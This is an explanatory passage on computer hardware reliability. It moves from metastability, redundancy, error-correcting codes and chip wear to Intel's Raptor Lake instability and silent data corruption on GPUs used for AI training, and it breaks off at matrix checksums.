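| 1,000 ps (one full clock cycle) | 4 × 10²⁹ years |

Designers usually provide the waiting time with a synchroniser, which is two registers in a row. If the first register is left between 0 and 1, it has most of a clock cycle to settle before the second one samples it. The signal may arrive one tick later, but it arrives as a proper 0 or 1.

The mean of 3,700 years between failures applies to a single synchroniser. *Eleven Ways to Boost Your Synchronizer* (2014) mentions chips with thousands of places where signals pass between clocks, and the University of Washington's *Calculating probability of failure* points out that their failure rates add up. A chip with 1,000 of these synchronisers would fail every 3.7 years on average, and a group of 10,000 such chips would have a failure about every three hours. Because the failure rate falls exponentially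 with waiting time, having each synchroniser wait another 161 ps would reduce the rate for the whole group to one failure in 3,700 years.

Mistakes about the time constant are serious because of the same exponential. Ginosar considers a chip at low voltage and high temperature, where the time constant is 100 ps instead of 10 ps. Even if the input changes only 1,000 times a second, waiting one full cycle leads to a failure every minute or two, while waiting three cycles gives more than 1,000 years between failures. The formula also assumes that inputs arrive at random times. Kinniment (2009) warns that they can be "malicious" and always cause metastability, so the interference premise matters here too.

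Ginosar also describes an interplanetary spacecraft, identified only as J, that ran for a year of tests without a fault and then destroyed its power supply. Two synchronisers had read the same input, and one settled on 1 while the other settled on 0. This put the control logic in an inconsistent state, and it switched on too many units at once. Each synchroniser had produced a valid bit, but the design was wrong to synchronise the same input in two separate circuits.

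### Reliable machines from unreliable gates

Noise margins protect against small deviations, but not against a gate giving a completely wrong output, such as a 0 instead of a 1. Early computers used vacuum tubes, which failed this way often enough that people wondered whether a large machine could work at all.

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design some of those computers, studied the problem in lectures published in 1956. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), he assumed that every gate gives the wrong output with a fixed probability ε, independently of the others. The final answer therefore cannot be more reliable than the last gate, which delivers it. Within that limit, its reliability depends on whether errors build up in the earlier gates.

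Suppose three copies of a circuit each have a probability η of a wrong output. A majority gate takes the three outputs and passes on whichever value at least two of them share. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The majority gate may also make an error of its own, so the new probability of a wrong result is

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose a majority gate's error rate, ε, is 1 per cent and the copies are wrong 10 per cent of the time. One round of voting reduces the error to 3.7 per cent. Feeding three such results into another majority gate reduces it to 1.4 per cent, and further rounds bring it close to 1.03 per cent, only slightly more than the error of a single gate.

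This works only if ε is below 1/6, for much the same reason that a digital gate needs gain. A plot of η* against η is steepest at η = 1/2, where a circuit is no better than a coin toss. The slope there is 1.5 × (1 − 2ε), which is greater than 1 only if ε is less than 1/6. If ε is larger, each round brings the result closer to a coin toss instead of moving it towards a definite answer.

A real computer must also do calculations between the votes. Von Neumann proved that this is possible if ε is below 0.73 per cent, but the construction in his proof roughly triples the number of gates with every step of the calculation. A calculation with 160 successive steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

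He therefore proposed multiplexing, a method that needs fewer components, in which a bundle of wires carries each bit. If at least 93 per cent of the wires are on, the bundle represents a 1, and if at most 7 per cent are on, it represents a 0. After each operation, an extra layer of gates combines randomly chosen wires from the bundle to bring it closer to all on or all off. This method tolerates error rates up to 1.07 per cent. For example, a machine might have 2,500 vacuum tubes that each operate every 5 microseconds and make an error once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours between failures, it would need 14,000 wires in each bundle. With 17,500, it would be about 1,600 times more reliable.

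Later mathematicians found how much error gates can tolerate in principle. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that the limit for gates with two inputs is about 8.9 per cent, at least in circuits where each gate feeds only one other. He also gives a formula by Evans and Schulman for gates with an odd number of inputs. The limit is one sixth for three inputs, as in von Neumann's simple argument, and about 23 per cent for five.

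Circuits with noisy gates need more time as well as more parts. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) presents a lower limit on how many gates a signal must pass through in sequence. For circuits with very many inputs, built from two-input gates, this minimum is about 6 per cent higher than with perfect gates if each gate has a 1 per cent error rate, and about 44 per cent higher if the error rate is 5 per cent.

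Ordinary chips do not use bundles of 14,000 wires, because their gates fail far less often than vacuum tubes did. The theorem shows that gates need not be perfect, but it assumes that errors are independent. Von Neumann called a constant error rate, independent of time and of earlier inputs, "an unrealistic assumption". Real gates may fail more often with some inputs than others, and their error rates may change with age or surroundings.

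### Error-correcting memory

Stored bits also need protection, because information held anywhere during a computation decays and "must be actively maintained" (Gács 1986). Error-correcting codes can protect them with far less memory than keeping three copies of everything. Richard Hamming devised a well-known family of these codes at Bell Labs around 1950.

The simplest useful Hamming code stores four data bits in seven positions. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

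- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

For the data 1011, the stored word is 0110011. If the bit in position 6 flips, the memory contains 0110001. Check 1 passes, but checks 2 and 4 fail. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 6, the position of the wrong bit. The computer then flips that bit back. This always works for a single error, because every position belongs to a different combination of groups.

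The code can't correct two errors at once. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, and the computer wrongly flips position 5. Designers therefore add one more bit that makes the total number of 1s even. After two flips the total is still even but some checks fail, which lets the computer detect that it can't correct the error. A common version for computer memory protects 64 data bits with 8 extra bits, an addition of 12.5 per cent, compared with 200 per cent for keeping three full copies.

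The computer must also find single errors before another occurs in the same word. Suppose each bit independently has a one in a billion chance of flipping between two checks of the memory. A 72-bit word then has about a 7 in 100 million chance of at least one error, but only about a 3 in 10¹⁵ chance of two or more. Checking ten times as often makes a double error a hundred times less likely in each interval, but there are ten times as many intervals, so double errors become ten times rarer overall.

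A single particle of radiation can flip several neighbouring cells at once, which breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Designers can store the bits of each word far apart, so that one particle causes single errors in several words instead of several errors in one. But a memory code protects only stored data, so it will not correct a wrong product that the processor calculates and then stores.

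### Voting among three machines

Engineers can catch wrong calculations by running the same calculation on several machines. Comparing the results from two machines can reveal an error but not which machine made it. With three machines, a voter can take the majority's answer, an arrangement called triple modular redundancy.

Suppose each of the three machines, or modules, works with probability R and fails independently of the others. All three work with probability R³, and exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R). The system works in either case, so its reliability is the sum, 3R² − 2R³.

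| Reliability of one module | Reliability of three with voting |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9997 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 |

For modules that work 99 per cent of the time, voting reduces the chance of failure from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent. If the modules work less than half the time, voting makes failure more likely, because the majority will usually be wrong. In the same way, a jury whose members are usually mistaken becomes less reliable as it grows. This calculation is slightly pessimistic because it counts every double failure as a system failure, although two broken modules may give different wrong answers and so warn the operator.

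Because reliability falls over time, a system with voting is more reliable than a single module on short missions but less reliable on long ones. With a constant failure rate and no repairs, its mean life is only 5/6 that of a single module. If a single module lasts 10,000 hours on average, the system averages 8,333. On a 100-hour mission, the single module has a 1 per cent chance of failing and the system only 0.03 per cent.

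The voter can also fail. If its failure probability is 0.1 per cent, it causes more than three times as many failures as the modules do, and the total failure probability rises to about 0.13 per cent. Engineers can use three voters in the middle of a calculation, but a system that must finally give a single answer still depends on one component to deliver it.

### Failures with a shared cause

Three computers in one cabinet may share a power supply, a cooling fan and a clock. If the fan stops, all three may overheat. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason.

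Suppose that each module still fails with a probability of 1 per cent, but a tenth of those failures come from a cause that stops every module at once. This shared cause has a probability of 0.1 per cent, and voting cannot correct it. The other failures, with a probability of 0.9 per cent per module, are independent and give a system failure probability of 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³, or 0.024 per cent. The total is about 0.12 per cent, four times the estimate that assumes all failures are independent.

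| Number of modules | System failure if all failures are independent | System failure if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.030% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

If failures are independent, going from three modules to five makes the system 30 times less likely to fail. With the shared cause, adding modules hardly helps, because the system's failure probability can't fall below 0.1 per cent. The error from assuming independence grows as the modules improve. If each module fails with a probability of 0.1 per cent and a tenth of failures are shared, three modules fail about 34 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. The share of one tenth is illustrative, and the true share is hard to measure because joint failures of good equipment are rare.

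Engineers can remove some shared causes by giving each module its own power supply and cooling, or by putting the modules in different rooms. They must also take care with the inputs, because three working computers that each sample the same outside signal near the moment it changes may read different values, as spacecraft J's synchronisers did, and then disagree.

Putting redundant processors in separate rooms does not protect against a mistake in their shared design. Three processors with the same faulty multiplier will return the same wrong product, and the voter will accept it. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, two identical navigation computers ran the same software. The two shut down within a tenth of a second of each other because a number was too large for the space reserved for it, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off.

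Different designs for the same task can help, though less than one might hope. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain, perhaps because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

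## Wear and the prediction of a chip's lifetime

Three processors that vote on every answer are usually the same model, bought together and kept at the same temperature, so they age together. The evidence that a chip keeps matching its design as it ages comes mainly from short tests in hot ovens and from theories that convert hours in the oven into years of ordinary use.

*Reliability Growth* (2015), a US National Research Council report on military equipment, distinguishes overstress failures, in which a single load is too much for the part, from wear-out failures, in which damage accumulates until the part can no longer bear its ordinary load. Margins against wear are harder to set because there is generally no sharp temperature or current limit below which a part lasts indefinitely.

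### How wires and transistors wear out

In *electromigration*, the electrons flowing through a very thin wire push some of its metal atoms along. A gap grows where atoms leave, which raises the resistance and slows signals, and eventually the wire breaks. Where atoms pile up, the metal may touch a neighbouring wire and cause a short circuit.

*Insulator breakdown* happens in the transistors. The gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, sits on an insulating layer a few nanometres thick. The voltage across this layer slowly creates defects at random places. Once enough of them line up, current leaks through. The chip then wastes power, and eventually the gate may lose control of the transistor. The layer's life depends strongly on the voltage. If it varies as the voltage to the power −40, a plausible figure for a very thin insulator, then 5 per cent more voltage cuts it to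 about one seventh.

*Bias temperature instability* slows transistors without breaking them. While a transistor is on, electric charges get trapped in the insulator and at its boundary with the silicon. The transistor then needs a higher voltage to switch on, so it switches later, although it also leaks slightly less when it is off. Some of the charge escapes during the off periods, so part of the slowdown is temporary. The rest builds up quickly at first. If it grows roughly as the sixth root of time, as engineers often find, about half of the slowdown expected in ten years happens in the first 57 days.

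*Hot-carrier damage* occurs mostly while a transistor is switching, so it affects busy circuits more than idle ones. Electrons crossing the strong electric field at one end of the transistor can gain enough energy to break chemical bonds at the edge of the insulator. The transistor then carries less current and switches more slowly. In older kinds of transistor this damage was worst in the cold, but in many newer ones heat makes it worse.

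The chip rated at 2.0 GHz had a 5 per cent allowance for ageing. That allowance has to cover the combined slowing from all these causes, but it does not protect against a broken wire or a failed insulator.

### How heat speeds up wear

Most of these processes require atoms, charges or chemical bonds to get over an energy barrier. The height of the barrier is the activation energy, Ea, which engineers measure in electronvolts (eV). Heat makes atoms vibrate, and the share of them with enough energy to cross the barrier rises steeply with temperature. The Arrhenius equation, which comes from chemistry, gives the speed of such a process:

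rate = A × e^(−Ea / kT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, and A is a constant for the process. Engineers comparing two temperatures don't need to know A, because it cancels. One hour at a hot temperature T2 does as much damage as this many hours at a cooler temperature T1:

e^[(Ea / k) × (1/T1 − 1/T2)]

For electromigration, the current matters too. Black's equation, which dates from the 1960s, gives the average time until a wire fails:

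mean time to failure = A × J^(−n) × e^(Ea / kT)

J is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area, and n is usually between 1 and 2. The last exponent is positive this time because a slower process means a longer life. Suppose a wire lasts 10 years on average at 100 °C, with n at 2 and an activation energy of 0.9 eV. If the chip runs 10 degrees hotter, the average life halves, and if the wire also carries 10 per cent more current, it drops to 4 years. A designer who expects such conditions can make the wire wider, since doubling its width halves J and makes the wire last four times as long.

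### A thousand hours in an oven

Before selling a new chip, a manufacturer tests a sample at high temperature. A common test runs 231 chips, in three batches of 77, for 1,000 hours at 125 °C. Suppose none of them fails, the buyer will run the chips at 55 °C, and the activation energy is 0.7 eV, a conventional choice.

1. In kelvins the two temperatures are 328 and 398. The formula gives e^4.35, so an hour in the oven counts as about 78 hours of use.
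2. Each chip has therefore aged by 78,000 hours, or 8.9 years, and the 231 chips together have completed 18 million device-hours.
3. By the 3/n rule for tests without failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 166 FIT.
4. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose one every 25 days.

The true failure rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show it. The result also changes a lot with the assumptions:

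| Activation energy | Temperature in use | Hours of use per test hour | Upper bound | 10,000 chips could lose one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 eV | 55 °C | 78 | 166 FIT | 25 days |
| 0.7 eV | 80 °C | 13 | 963 FIT | 4 days |
| 0.5 eV | 55 °C | 22 | 579 FIT | 7 days |
| 0.9 eV | 55 °C | 269 | 48 FIT | 87 days |

All four rows describe the same test, in which 231 chips survived 1,000 hours. A processor under heavy load can easily reach 80 °C, and at that temperature the test represents only a year and a half of use.

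The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but wear makes the rate rise with age. Without that assumption, the 231 survivors still show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1.3 per cent of such chips fail within 8.9 years at 55 °C. In the cluster that is about 130 chips, the same total as one failure every 25 days. But if the cause is wear, most of the 130 could fail in the last year, about one every three days. The test provides no evidence about the tenth year.

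The prediction also uses a single activation energy for every way the chip might fail. Heat hardly speeds up some kinds of damage, and an hour in the oven causes less of the older sort of hot-carrier damage than an hour of normal use. Manufacturers often raise the voltage as well, which speeds up insulator breakdown but requires another formula and another assumed constant. An oven at a steady temperature doesn't reproduce the damage from repeated heating and cooling, which can crack the solder under a chip because the materials expand by different amounts. The 231 chips must also be typical of the millions that the factory will make later, which is the build premise again.

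### The military handbook and its critics

Designers often want a failure rate before there are any chips to test. For decades, many of them looked it up in MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook. Its 1965 edition gave every integrated circuit the same rate of 0.4 failures per million hours, or 400 FIT. Later editions gave each type of part a base rate and multiplied it by adjustment factors. One common kind of transistor had five factors: temperature, power rating, voltage, quality and environment. The handbook's compilers got the numbers by fitting curves to records of past failures.

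The National Research Council panel concluded that the handbook and its descendants have "grave deficiencies" and wanted the military to stop using all of them. The panel considered the assumption of a constant failure rate known to be false, since it leaves out both ends of the bathtub curve. It also objected that the handbook left out the causes of failure, treated heat and vibration only as multipliers of the failure rate, and could not cover new technology without failure records.

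*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015), an appendix to the panel's report, collects evidence of the handbook's prediction errors. The handbook's formula for small memory chips, when extended to a larger chip, predicted an average of 13 seconds between failures. For 14 commercial and aviation products, the measured time between failures ranged from about half the predicted time to 12 times as long. An army survey of military systems found that almost all the predictions were too optimistic, by factors of between 1.2 and 218. Because the predictions err in both directions, no fixed correction would repair them, and they can't be called conservative.

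In a 1987 army test of radios from nine vendors, two radios had the same predicted average of 2,000 hours between failures, but one averaged 624 hours and the other 51. A third, predicted to average 2,304 hours, averaged 6,903. The predictions had some value as a ranking, since the vendor with the highest prediction came second in the test, but a buyer could not have relied on them to choose between two bids.

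Better data on parts would not have solved the problem, because parts caused only 16 and 22 per cent of failures in two surveys of electronic systems that Peter and colleagues cite. The rest came from design, manufacturing, software, management and other sources that a list of parts does not include.

The handbook has nevertheless remained in use. In a 2008 survey, 80 per cent of respondents still used it, although the revision *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995) is marked as guidance only. Intertek Inform, which sells standards, lists the handbook as current in *MIL-HDBK-217 Revision F Notice 1* (2022). Contracts often required it, and people with no special training can get an answer from it quickly.

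Peter and colleagues go further than their evidence in calling every method based on a constant failure rate fundamentally flawed. A constant rate is right for faults caused by cosmic rays, and it can describe a large fleet fairly well if operators keep replacing failed units, because the fleet then contains units of every age. It poorly describes 10,000 identical chips installed in the same month.

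### Physics of failure

The panel recommends physics of failure, an approach that starts from the ways a product can break. For each part, engineers identify the possible failure mechanisms and where they would act, choose a model for each mechanism, and determine how much the model's inputs vary. They then calculate how reliability falls with time, and accept the design only if reliability stays high enough for the required life. For a chip's power wires, the mechanism would be electromigration, and engineers would model it with Black's equation, using the widths, currents and temperatures of those wires. Each mechanism has its own activation energy, so engineers don't have to pick one value for the whole chip.

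Designers can use physics-of-failure calculations to find out what to change. A calculation might show that one wire is too narrow, whereas a handbook prediction that falls short of the target only gives them reason to run the chip cooler or use better parts. The physics-of-failure method also works for new products, as long as they fail by known mechanisms.

The main weakness of physics of failure is that engineers can't model a mechanism nobody has thought of. They also need to know how people will use the product. The panel gives the example of two identical computers that will age differently because one sits by a sunny window and the other near an air conditioner. Peter and colleagues suggest installing sensors to record the actual conditions, which helps with units already in use but not with the original prediction. They also concede that combining many mechanisms into a figure for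 a whole system can be hard. The panel says that physics of failure has often performed better than the handbook, and it is surely the sounder starting point. But engineers can't infer how accurate it is from the handbook's large errors alone.

### Intel's 13th and 14th generation processors

Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors, which went on sale in late 2022 and late 2023, show that a mass-produced chip can wear out early. Tom's Hardware dates the first signs of trouble to late 2022. Over the following year, many owners reported crashing games, unstable browsers and system failures.

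By August 2024, Intel had found that the minimum operating voltage of affected chips had risen significantly on several cores (the separate processors within a chip). Below this voltage, a core doesn't work correctly because its signals arrive too late, and programs keep crashing or freezing. Intel said that periods of excessive voltage had caused the rise and that their effects could accumulate.

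The excess came partly from Intel's microcode, the low-level software that controls a processor's requests to the motherboard for voltage. In a Q&A titled *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors*, Intel said that a microcode algorithm had been making incorrect requests. The 12th generation was not at risk because it used lower voltages and top speeds.

In September 2024, Hannaford's statement for Intel, *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, traced the problem to wear in a circuit in the clock tree, the network that distributes the clock signal within a core. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit prematurely, and the clock's duty cycle shifted.

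The duty cycle is the share of each clock period during which the signal is high. At 5 GHz a period lasts 200 ps, so with a duty cycle of 50 per cent the signal is high for 100 ps and low for 100 ps. If the duty cycle drifts to 45 per cent, the high phase shrinks to 90 ps, and an operation that needs 95 ps but must finish within that phase will fail. More voltage would speed up the transistors enough to meet the deadline, which is why a worn chip has a higher minimum voltage. Intel did not say which wear mechanism was responsible. It may be bias temperature instability, though this is a guess, because a clock circuit that stops in one state keeps some transistors on and others off, so they age unequally.

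Hannaford listed four conditions that could cause the damage, and Intel later found another variant of the last one:

| Source of the stress | Remedy | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard settings that exceeded Intel's power guidance | Intel's default settings | May 2024 |
| Microcode that let the fastest models (i9) run at high speed even when hot | Microcode 0x125 | June 2024 |
| Microcode that requested high voltages too often and for too long | Microcode 0x129, which limits requests above 1.55 volts | August 2024 |
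| Requests for high voltage while the chip was idle or lightly loaded | Microcode 0x12B | September 2024 |
| Rising voltage in systems that ran for days under a light load | Microcode 0x12F | May 2025 |

Intel said the 2025 update did not change its account of the root cause. heise online's *Intel Raptor Lake* (the chips' code name) noted that Intel had considered the matter closed the previous September.

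In Intel's tests, 0x12B made no measurable difference to speed compared with 0x125, so the excess voltage it removed had apparently not benefited users. But an update can't reverse wear. Tom's Hardware's *Intel slapped with class action lawsuit for Raptor Lake CPU instability issues* explains that a chip with a damaged clock circuit needs replacing. Intel extended the warranty worldwide by two years, to a maximum of five years from purchase. The class action lawsuit, from November 2024, alleges that Intel knew of the defect from its own tests before the plaintiff bought a chip in January 2023.

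Intel also confirmed a manufacturing fault separate from ageing, in which the tiny vertical connections between layers of wiring oxidised. It said it had corrected the fault in early 2023 and could link only a small number of the instability reports to it. An owner has no practical way to tell which problem a chip has, because the symptoms are similar.

In the summer of 2025, PC Gamer reported that the Mozilla engineer Gabriele Svelto could tell from Firefox crash reports on these processors which European countries were having heat waves. One would expect this from chips with almost no timing margin left. But Svelto also found that crashes fell sharply with microcode version 0x12C and returned with 0x12F. In 2026 Mozilla changed Firefox to avoid some of the crashes. Digital Citizen's *Firefox update fixes long running crash problem on Intel Raptor Lake PCs* links these crashes to two processor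 problems, RPL050 and RPL060, which could make a core read wrong or outdated data. If that is right, some of the crashes came from a flaw present when the chips were new, rather than from wear.

### Which premise failed, and would more margin have helped?

The ageing premise failed most directly, since chips that had worked correctly stopped doing so within a few years. They aged early because the voltage was too high, so the envelope premise failed as well. Motherboard makers caused some of the excess voltage, but the processor's own microcode caused much of it, so an owner who followed every instruction could still end up with a damaged chip. The model premise probably failed too. Intel must have expected its clock circuits to age, but either its predictions or its tests failed to show how vulnerable this one was. A test at constant high load, for instance, might not have revealed a problem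 that arises when the chip is nearly idle.

Whether a larger margin would have prevented the failures depends on the kind of margin. The usual guardband is extra voltage, but extra voltage caused the wear in these chips, so a larger guardband could have made them fail sooner.

A lower clock speed is safer, because it leaves more time for each operation and lets the chip use less voltage. How much it extends the chip's life depends on how the wear progresses. Suppose a circuit would normally use up a 5 per cent timing allowance in ten years, with the slowdown growing as the sixth root of time. If excess voltage makes the slowdown 20 per cent greater at every age, the allowance lasts only 3.3 years. Lowering the clock speed to allow 6 per cent would restore the full ten years, and 7 per cent would last 25 years, longer than almost anyone keeps a computer. If the slowdown grew in proportion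 to time instead, 7 per cent would last less than 12 years.

Intel's statements do not include the rate at which the clock circuit aged, so we can't tell how much slower the chips would have had to run. The 12th generation suggests that lower speeds and voltages would have been enough for a normal working life. If so, more margin would have prevented most of the failures, although it only delays wear. Correcting the voltage requests was the better remedy because it did not measurably slow the chips, but many were already damaged by then.

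## Silent errors in data centres that train AI

The worn Intel processors crashed programs, so their owners at least knew that something was wrong. A chip can also return a wrong number while the program carries on normally, which engineers call silent data corruption. This is especially dangerous in data centres that train AI models, where thousands of GPUs calculate together for weeks and each step starts from the results of the previous one. The operators of these data centres have collected some of the best evidence on two premises of worst-case design, that a chip matches its design when it leaves the factory (the build premise) and that it continues to match it as it ages (the ageing premise).

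### Early findings at Meta, Google and Alibaba

Meta began investigating silent errors in its processors in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes in detail one of the hundreds of bad processors the company had found. The errors were repeatable, which cosmic rays could not explain, because a stray particle flips a bit at random and usually leaves the chip undamaged. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem at Google, with a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. *SiliFuzz* (2021) reports that often only one core on a chip is bad, and describes a Google system that finds such cores by running the same tests on many machines and comparing the results.

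Alibaba published a study of its own processors in 2023. Between 72 and 98 per cent of the corruptions involved a single wrong bit, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta blamed silent corruption for six unplanned interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. That is one interruption every nine days, or about 290 per billion GPU-hours. Google estimated that it had one silent corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These counts exclude errors that nobody noticed.

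### Defective chips that pass the factory's tests

The industry aims for no more than 100 to 500 defective chips per million over the chips' lifetime. Google has seen a rate at least ten times higher. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, whatever the type of chip. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. This silent corruption rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and newer platforms were not clearly better than older ones.

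If 1 chip in 1,000 is bad in this way, a cluster of 10,000 chips should contain about ten bad ones. The chance that it contains none is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the build premise is almost certainly false for at least one chip.

Factory tests miss some defective chips partly because the tests are short. Testing a chip for more than several minutes is usually considered impractical, but some useful tests take hours. Google checked part of the work of AI chips that it already knew to be defective, and found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. Radiation causes errors far less often, but even at this rate, ten minutes of similar work would expose the defect only about once in 6,500 attempts. Factory tests do better because engineers choose patterns that exercise the circuits thoroughly, but they can't try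 every pattern.

On one widely used server platform, a few days of testing before the machines went into service found 12 per cent of the defective machines. Later tests found another 29 per cent, operators' monitoring of crashes and other suspicious events found 49 per cent, and checks inside the applications found the other 10 per cent.

Google returns fewer than a tenth of its defective chips to the manufacturers for analysis. The manufacturers found nothing wrong with 36 per cent of those, much as disk vendors had found with many returned disks. Another 29 per cent failed tests they had once passed, so they had degraded since leaving the factory.

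### Thirty-five million GPU-hours at ByteDance

In July 2026 two teams from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and its university partners published studies of the GPUs that train the company's language models. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a system that looks for errors that raise no alarm by checking some of the arithmetic while a model trains. In 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure, such as a result of NaN ("not a number", the value that computers use for an undefined result).

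The team could make the errors in every incident recur on the same GPU, so each incident came from a lasting hardware fault, but the errors did not recur on every run. One GPU ran the same small training program 50 times and made an error in one run. The engineers traced the error to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was about −8.58 × 10²⁰. The GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity instead. On another GPU, a single matrix unit was at fault, and ordinary arithmetic circuits next to it handled the same inputs correctly. On a third, one bit of a stored number flipped in memory, and the error-correcting code did not catch it.

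Thirteen faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours is about 370 per billion GPU-hours, or 370 FIT. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs runs for 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so at this rate operators would find a faulty GPU about every 11 days. Over a year, they would find faults in about 1 GPU in 300.

This rate is a rough estimate. With only 13 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 200 to 640 per billion, or one faulty GPU every 7 to 21 days. Aegis also missed some errors. To save time, it checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications and left some parts of the model unchecked. The team found one further faulty GPU by other means. The GPUs had all passed strict stress tests beforehand, so an operator with weaker tests would probably find more faulty ones.

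The rate may not have been constant either. Thirteen of the 18 incidents happened in the first half of the period and five in the second, while engineers were removing faulty GPUs. If incidents were equally likely in both halves, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10 per cent of the time. But if the decline was real, some of the early incidents came from GPUs that had been faulty from the start, and the rate at which healthy GPUs become faulty is lower than 370 per billion.

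### Twenty-three defective GPUs

In *SDCs in the Wild*, the other ByteDance team (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs. Stress tests based on real training work had exposed ten of them, and the other 13 had disrupted training.

A quarter of the errors first appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, another quarter within two months, 10 per cent within six months and the remaining 40 per cent after around a year. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the main cause is gradual wear, and the manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had changed the electrical resistance of some circuits. Mitra and colleagues do not attribute the failures they saw to end-of-life ageing, because most of their chips failed much too early.

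The two teams may largely be describing the same thing. A year is early in a chip's life, and a weak spot left by the factory can get worse with use, in which case both the build premise and the ageing premise fail. A defect can also exist before anyone notices an error. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs made an error in only about 1 in 100 million repetitions of the same work, so it could have been faulty from the first day. Still, Zheng and colleagues found that error rates usually climbed once errors had started, which an unchanging defect would not explain.

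Whether a defective GPU made errors depended heavily on what it was calculating. Errors first appeared in matrix multiplication for 17 per cent of the GPUs, and in various other operations for the rest. The team used several number formats to test four GPUs that multiplied matrices wrongly. All four gave correct results in both 16-bit formats, which are common in AI training, but each failed in a 32-bit or 64-bit format. In another test, which varied the size of the input numbers, one GPU made errors only within certain ranges, and those errors were below 0.001. Temperatures, clock speeds and counts of memory errors looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones.

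Such faults waste a lot of engineers' time. In one case, engineers restarted a training run ten times from the same saved state. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, jumped in six of the runs, at different points. A bug in the program would normally have made it jump at the same point each time. In another case, a GPU miscalculated a remainder. The program crashed some lines later, when it used the result to look something up, so the error message pointed to code that was correct.

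A larger safety margin would prevent some of these errors. Tyagi and colleagues distinguish circuits that have become slightly too slow from circuits stuck at 0 or 1. A slower clock gives a late signal time to arrive but does not fix a stuck wire. Late signals would be expected to cause intermittent errors that depend on the inputs, but a stuck wire can cause them too, since it may be harmless until a calculation needs the other value.

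### Why the catch rates differ

ByteDance's engineers once reported that the standard diagnostic tests caught about 70 per cent of faulty GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's tests on eight machines with known faults and caught two. The tools that Zheng and colleagues tried caught between 20 and 37.5 per cent.

Most of the difference probably arises because the eight machines had already passed a strict stress test before they joined the cluster. Suppose a test catches 70 of 100 faulty GPUs. A similar test will catch few of the remaining 30, because their faults are ones that this kind of test does not trigger. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since a test with a true catch rate of 70 per cent would catch two or fewer out of eight only about 1 per cent of the time.

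A test's catch rate also depends on how thoroughly people have looked for faults by other means. Nobody knows the true number of faulty GPUs, so researchers divide by the number they have found. When a more sensitive method finds GPUs with rarer errors, the older test's catch rate falls even though the test has not changed. Zheng and colleagues report that their method caught 100 per cent of real cases, but the sample appears to consist of the 40 GPUs that the method itself had found. Its 91 per cent catch rate on artificial errors is more informative.

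Repeating a test several times can still miss a faulty GPU. The GPU that went wrong in 1 run out of 50 has an 82 per cent chance of passing ten runs in a row. A 95 per cent chance of seeing an error would require about 150 runs on that GPU, and about 300 million repetitions on the GPU that fails once in 100 million. One GPU passed every offline test immediately after a reboot, but its errors came back a month later.

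### Checksums

Much of AI training consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. There is a cheap way to check the result. If A and B are matrices and **1** is a column of ones, then

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up the entries in each row. The left side therefore gives the row sums of the finished product. The right side adds up each row of B first, then multiplies A by the resulting column. Both should give the same answer.

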